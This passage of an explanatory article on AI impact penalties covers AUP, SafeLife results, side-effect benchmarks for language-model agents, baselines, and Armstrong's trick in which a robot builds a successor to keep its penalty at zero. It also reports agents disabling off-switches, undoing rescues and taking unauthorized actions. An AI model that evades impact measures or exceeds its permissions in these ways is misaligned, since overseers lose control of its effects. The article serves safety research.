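| Keep the lamp on | 99 | 100 | 8.6 |
| Keep the lamp off | 100 | 99 | 9.6 |
| Keep the yard clear | 100 | 100 | 9.6 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 2 | 271.3 |
| Sum of changes ÷ 299 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.91 |

Pressing the lamp button takes the same effort as starting the machines, but starting the machines has about 136 times the impact. If the lamp button does the task with probability 0.90 and the machines do it with probability 0.999, an impact penalty makes the agent press the lamp button at any μ from about 0.11 to about 134. No effort penalty makes the agent press the lamp button in this case.

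Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method on five small grid puzzles. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent that could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. In the crate puzzle, five of these goals were enough. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase puzzles. It penalizes only lost options, while AUP also penalizes gained ones, such as those an agent gains by avoiding being switched off.

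Designers still have to choose μ. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that gradually lowering it from a high value can lead straight to a dangerous plan, as lowering λ can. There may also be no safe value, because people might report and discuss anything the AI did, and that alone could greatly change the future.

One of the proposals for getting useful work out of an AI with an impact penalty is to split the task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an asteroid, for example, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other calculates the vertical one. Each is designed to consider only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. People then combine the two coordinates to aim the laser. This fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

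### SafeLife: small moves on a living board

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life. An agent walks around a 26-by-26 grid and can add or remove one neighboring live cell at a time. It earns three points for each live cell it creates on a blue square and one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn nothing, but many are so fragile that one careless move destroys them. Some boards also contain spawners, which randomly produce yellow cells that can spread far beyond the spawner.

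The benchmark has 100 fixed boards for each type of task. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the cells on the board after the agent's run with those that would have been there without the agent. Since the growth is random, they average over 1,000 successive states in each case. The agent is never given this score, so the benchmark tests whether it can leave the green patterns alone without being told that they matter.

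They first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards without spawners, a weight of 1 cut damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, but also reduced performance on the creation task from 0.48 to 0.42. With spawners, the penalty made results worse. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board as it had been. In a third task, where the agent only had to walk to an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making it any safer.

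In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal and typically 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

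| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as much |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as much |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% as much |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% as much | 39% as much |

The result with spawners is the most encouraging, since the simple penalty usually left the agent with no reward on those boards. AUP has an advantage because it only lightly penalizes changes that are easy to undo. If the agent can move between two states in k steps each way, the move changes its prospects for any goal by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the maximum, where γ is the discount per step. At γ = 0.99, that is 1% for one step and about 10% for ten. The AUP agent could therefore push crates around freely.

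The experiment has limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training boards, and results varied between sets of boards. Damage tended to rise with the number of boards, though even at its worst setting, the AUP agent did less damage than the agent without a penalty. When they raised the penalty's weight well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. SafeLife's boards are also finite, so no pattern can grow indefinitely.

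### Impact penalties for language-model agents

A language model's world has no fixed list of states, and there is no simple way to calculate how well the model could pursue every other goal. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and found that low impact was still hard to formalize, especially in a form developers could build into an AI.

Recent benchmarks show why developers might want a penalty on impact. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes an innocent task but does damage along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an unauthorized action with side effects, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Models with similar success rates differed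 in this rate by a factor of 4.7, so the side effects were not simply a necessary part of completing the tasks.

The closest descendant of AUP for language models is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). Several smaller models score each action the agent is considering and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. During use, the penalty's weight rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each harmless one. With a target harm rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so the increases and decreases cancel out when one action in ten is harmful.

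The test used text adventures whose choices carry labels for ethical violations such as stealing or betrayal. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. Its average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, while always taking the most ethical choice earned 35.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, so in that game the penalty reduced violations without lowering the reward.

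The adjustment learns from harm that has already happened. This suits frequent small violations, but a runaway process may need to start only once to cause a catastrophe. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany monitoring of individual actions.

### Compared with what?

Most trouble with impact penalties comes from the baseline, the state with which the world is compared. When the baseline is the starting state, an agent resists every natural change, as it did with the spawners and the sushi. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted avoids this, but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward, the agent puts the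 vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Similarly, a robot that had put out a fire would have a reason to relight it.

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase and would incur another for breaking it afterwards. But doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an AI driving a car, which might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. This baseline also discourages some useful tidying. If a robot opens a gate to reach the well, closing it again counts as a second change.

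Delayed effects are a more serious problem with runaway processes. In the table above, the agent couldn't stop the machines. Suppose instead that it could stop them with one push on the next step. Starting them then delays each auxiliary goal by at most one step, so the penalty is no more than 0.01 before weighting, about the same as for the lamp. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the agent can then let the machines grow without being penalized further.

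Turner and colleagues found the same flaw in the off-switch puzzle. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now changes the agent's prospects of staying on by only 1 point. Losing those prospects altogether would be a change of 250 points at their discount factor of 0.996. Their remedy is to compare where the agent would end up if it disabled the switch or did nothing now, and then did nothing for several more steps. It would still be on in the first case and off in the second, so the penalty becomes large. The version without this look-ahead failed the puzzle.

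A look-ahead to one fixed moment misses whatever happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add up the differences at all later moments, with less weight on distant ones. At a discount of 0.99 per step, damage that begins after 100 steps counts for 37% of its full amount, but damage that begins after 500 steps counts for only 0.7%. An agent could avoid most of the penalty by choosing a slower process, if one is available. Designers can put more weight on the distant future, but then the agent has to predict it.

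### A successor that keeps the penalty at zero

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how a successor can defeat AUP. A robot in a small grid, with the parts of a second robot beside it, earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its impact penalty depends on how quickly it could get a robot to a red button.

The first robot assembles the parts and programs the successor to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. Then it attaches the legs. At every stage, the quickest way to the red button is still for the first robot to walk there itself, so its prospects haven't changed and it incurs no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which never incurs a penalty when the baseline is doing nothing at that moment. The successor can roam the grid without restriction.

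Looking ahead doesn't automatically solve this. If the look-ahead assumes that the first robot will behave in a particular way, the successor's program can keep the first robot's prospects unchanged while that robot behaves as assumed, and let the successor act freely otherwise. This trick fails if the assumed behavior is doing nothing, because the first robot really will do nothing and the successor can't tell the assumed case from the real one.

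A baseline in which the robot never acted restricts the successor more, but still less than it restricts the robot. In Armstrong's example, the robot starts eight squares from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it gets closer. To avoid the penalty, it has to take a 28-turn path to the blue button. The successor can get there in nine turns by going right past the red button, as long as nobody can order it to press that button. The robot therefore saves time by building the successor if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

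More generally, AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future choices. It can do this without a successor: a robot that made itself unable to turn could walk past the red button without gaining the ability to press it.

One reply is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that building a successor that makes the agent far better at its task raises the penalty. But the agent could time the successor's program so that pausing for a turn and continuing to build lead to the same expected result, and the comparison with doing nothing would again show no change. Nobody has proved that every version of AUP has a loophole like this. With many auxiliary goals, the successor would have to keep the expected results equal for all of them, which is hard. Armstrong expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to manage it, since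 a human has already found ways in simple cases.

Other measures are less vulnerable. The billions of readings in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal would register a flood no matter who caused it. But they wouldn't register a successor quietly gaining the ability to cause one, and a very powerful AI might be able to control the readings themselves.

### What an effort penalty still adds

An effort penalty doesn't repair this gap and can widen it. Suppose that in Armstrong's grid the reward shrinks by 1% per turn and building the successor takes five turns. The 28-turn walk then scores 0.755 and the successor strategy scores 0.869. If an effort penalty also subtracts 0.01 for each turn the first robot works, the scores become 0.475 and 0.819, which triples the successor's advantage.

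The two penalties can also pull against each other when the careful plan is more work. In the earlier disk-space test, deleting another team's file takes nine fewer calls than the careful cleanup and is 0.04 more likely to succeed. Suppose designers subtract d points for the impact of that deletion. The careful plan scores higher only if

d > 0.04 + 9λ

At λ = 0.02, d has to exceed 0.22, so designers who add an effort penalty to save money also have to raise the impact penalty. In the SafeLife experiments, an effort penalty would sometimes have favored the more destructive agent. On the boards with more green cells, that agent took only 472 steps per run, while the AUP agent took about 780. Near spawners, however, the AUP agent was both faster and safer.

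Effort penalties are still useful against wasted effort that an impact penalty misses because it changes almost nothing. A water-carrying robot that checks a full cauldron a million times has very little impact, but it wastes power and is never free for another job. A small effort penalty stops the checking. A penalty on computation may also discourage the agent from searching for gaps in the impact measure, though it can't stop the agent from using a gap it already knows.

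### Limits on the available plans

Designers can also remove extreme actions from the agent's options. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by how much their actions can change their surroundings, and puts an agent with a small set of actions near the bottom of the scale. For software agents, limiting the actions means granting only the permissions each task needs. An agent without access to another team's files can't delete them, however the effort and impact penalties are weighted, and designers don't have to choose a baseline for measuring impact.

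Permissions are less precise than they look. An assistant that is allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person, one of the failures that *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted. Designers also need to know what each tool does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that a widely used standard for connecting models to tools lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but that under the standard these labels are only hints.

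Human approval can cover the remaining dangerous steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. Once the agent has taken a step in the last two groups, a better planner or model can't fully undo it, so the check has to come before the step. *POLAR* (2026) scores a tool call by how reversible it is before the call runs. A call with an exact inverse gets a high score, one that needs compensation gets a lower score, and one that permanently uses something up gets zero. Such a check can catch a one-line deletion, which an effort penalty barely discourages. It works less well for a process that looks easy to stop at first, such as a trickle of water across a dam.

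Checking each action separately can also miss the total impact. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that several low-impact AIs might have a large impact together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated groups of agents whose actions each passed an individual check, and found that together they could exceed the owner's risk limit by up to 48 times. The paper instead proposes a shared budget that counts the irrecoverable loss from every action. This works like the effort cap, but limits permanent damage instead of effort. It kept every run within the limit when the losses were estimated correctly. Estimating them is still an open problem, because losses can be related and agents may understate them.

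A fixed end date can apply to the robot's goal, its passwords or the impact penalty. If the goal covers only the time until one o'clock, the robot has no reason to guard the cauldron forever. If its passwords expire at one o'clock, a successor that depends on them also loses access. Neither measure stops a flood or a program that has spread to other people's computers. Ending the impact penalty at one o'clock too would be a mistake, because the robot could then choose a process that does its damage at two.

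Aspiration-based designs change the agent's goal from maximizing a score to meeting a target. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs such agents. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. For example, an agent told to bring 100 kilograms of water into the workshop gains nothing by bringing more. At each step the agent sets a suitable target for the next step, and this method provably meets the overall target if that is possible.

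A target of 100 kilograms of water on average still allows an extreme plan. The robot could meet it by releasing the 1,000-tonne reservoir with probability one in 10,000 and otherwise doing nothing. An effort penalty would favor this gamble over ten trips to the well, since the robot almost never has to move. A penalty on average impact might favor it too, because the flood is so unlikely. SatisfIA therefore adds separate safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet a target. To exclude the gamble, such a criterion has to limit the damage in every outcome the agent deliberately allows, not just the average damage.
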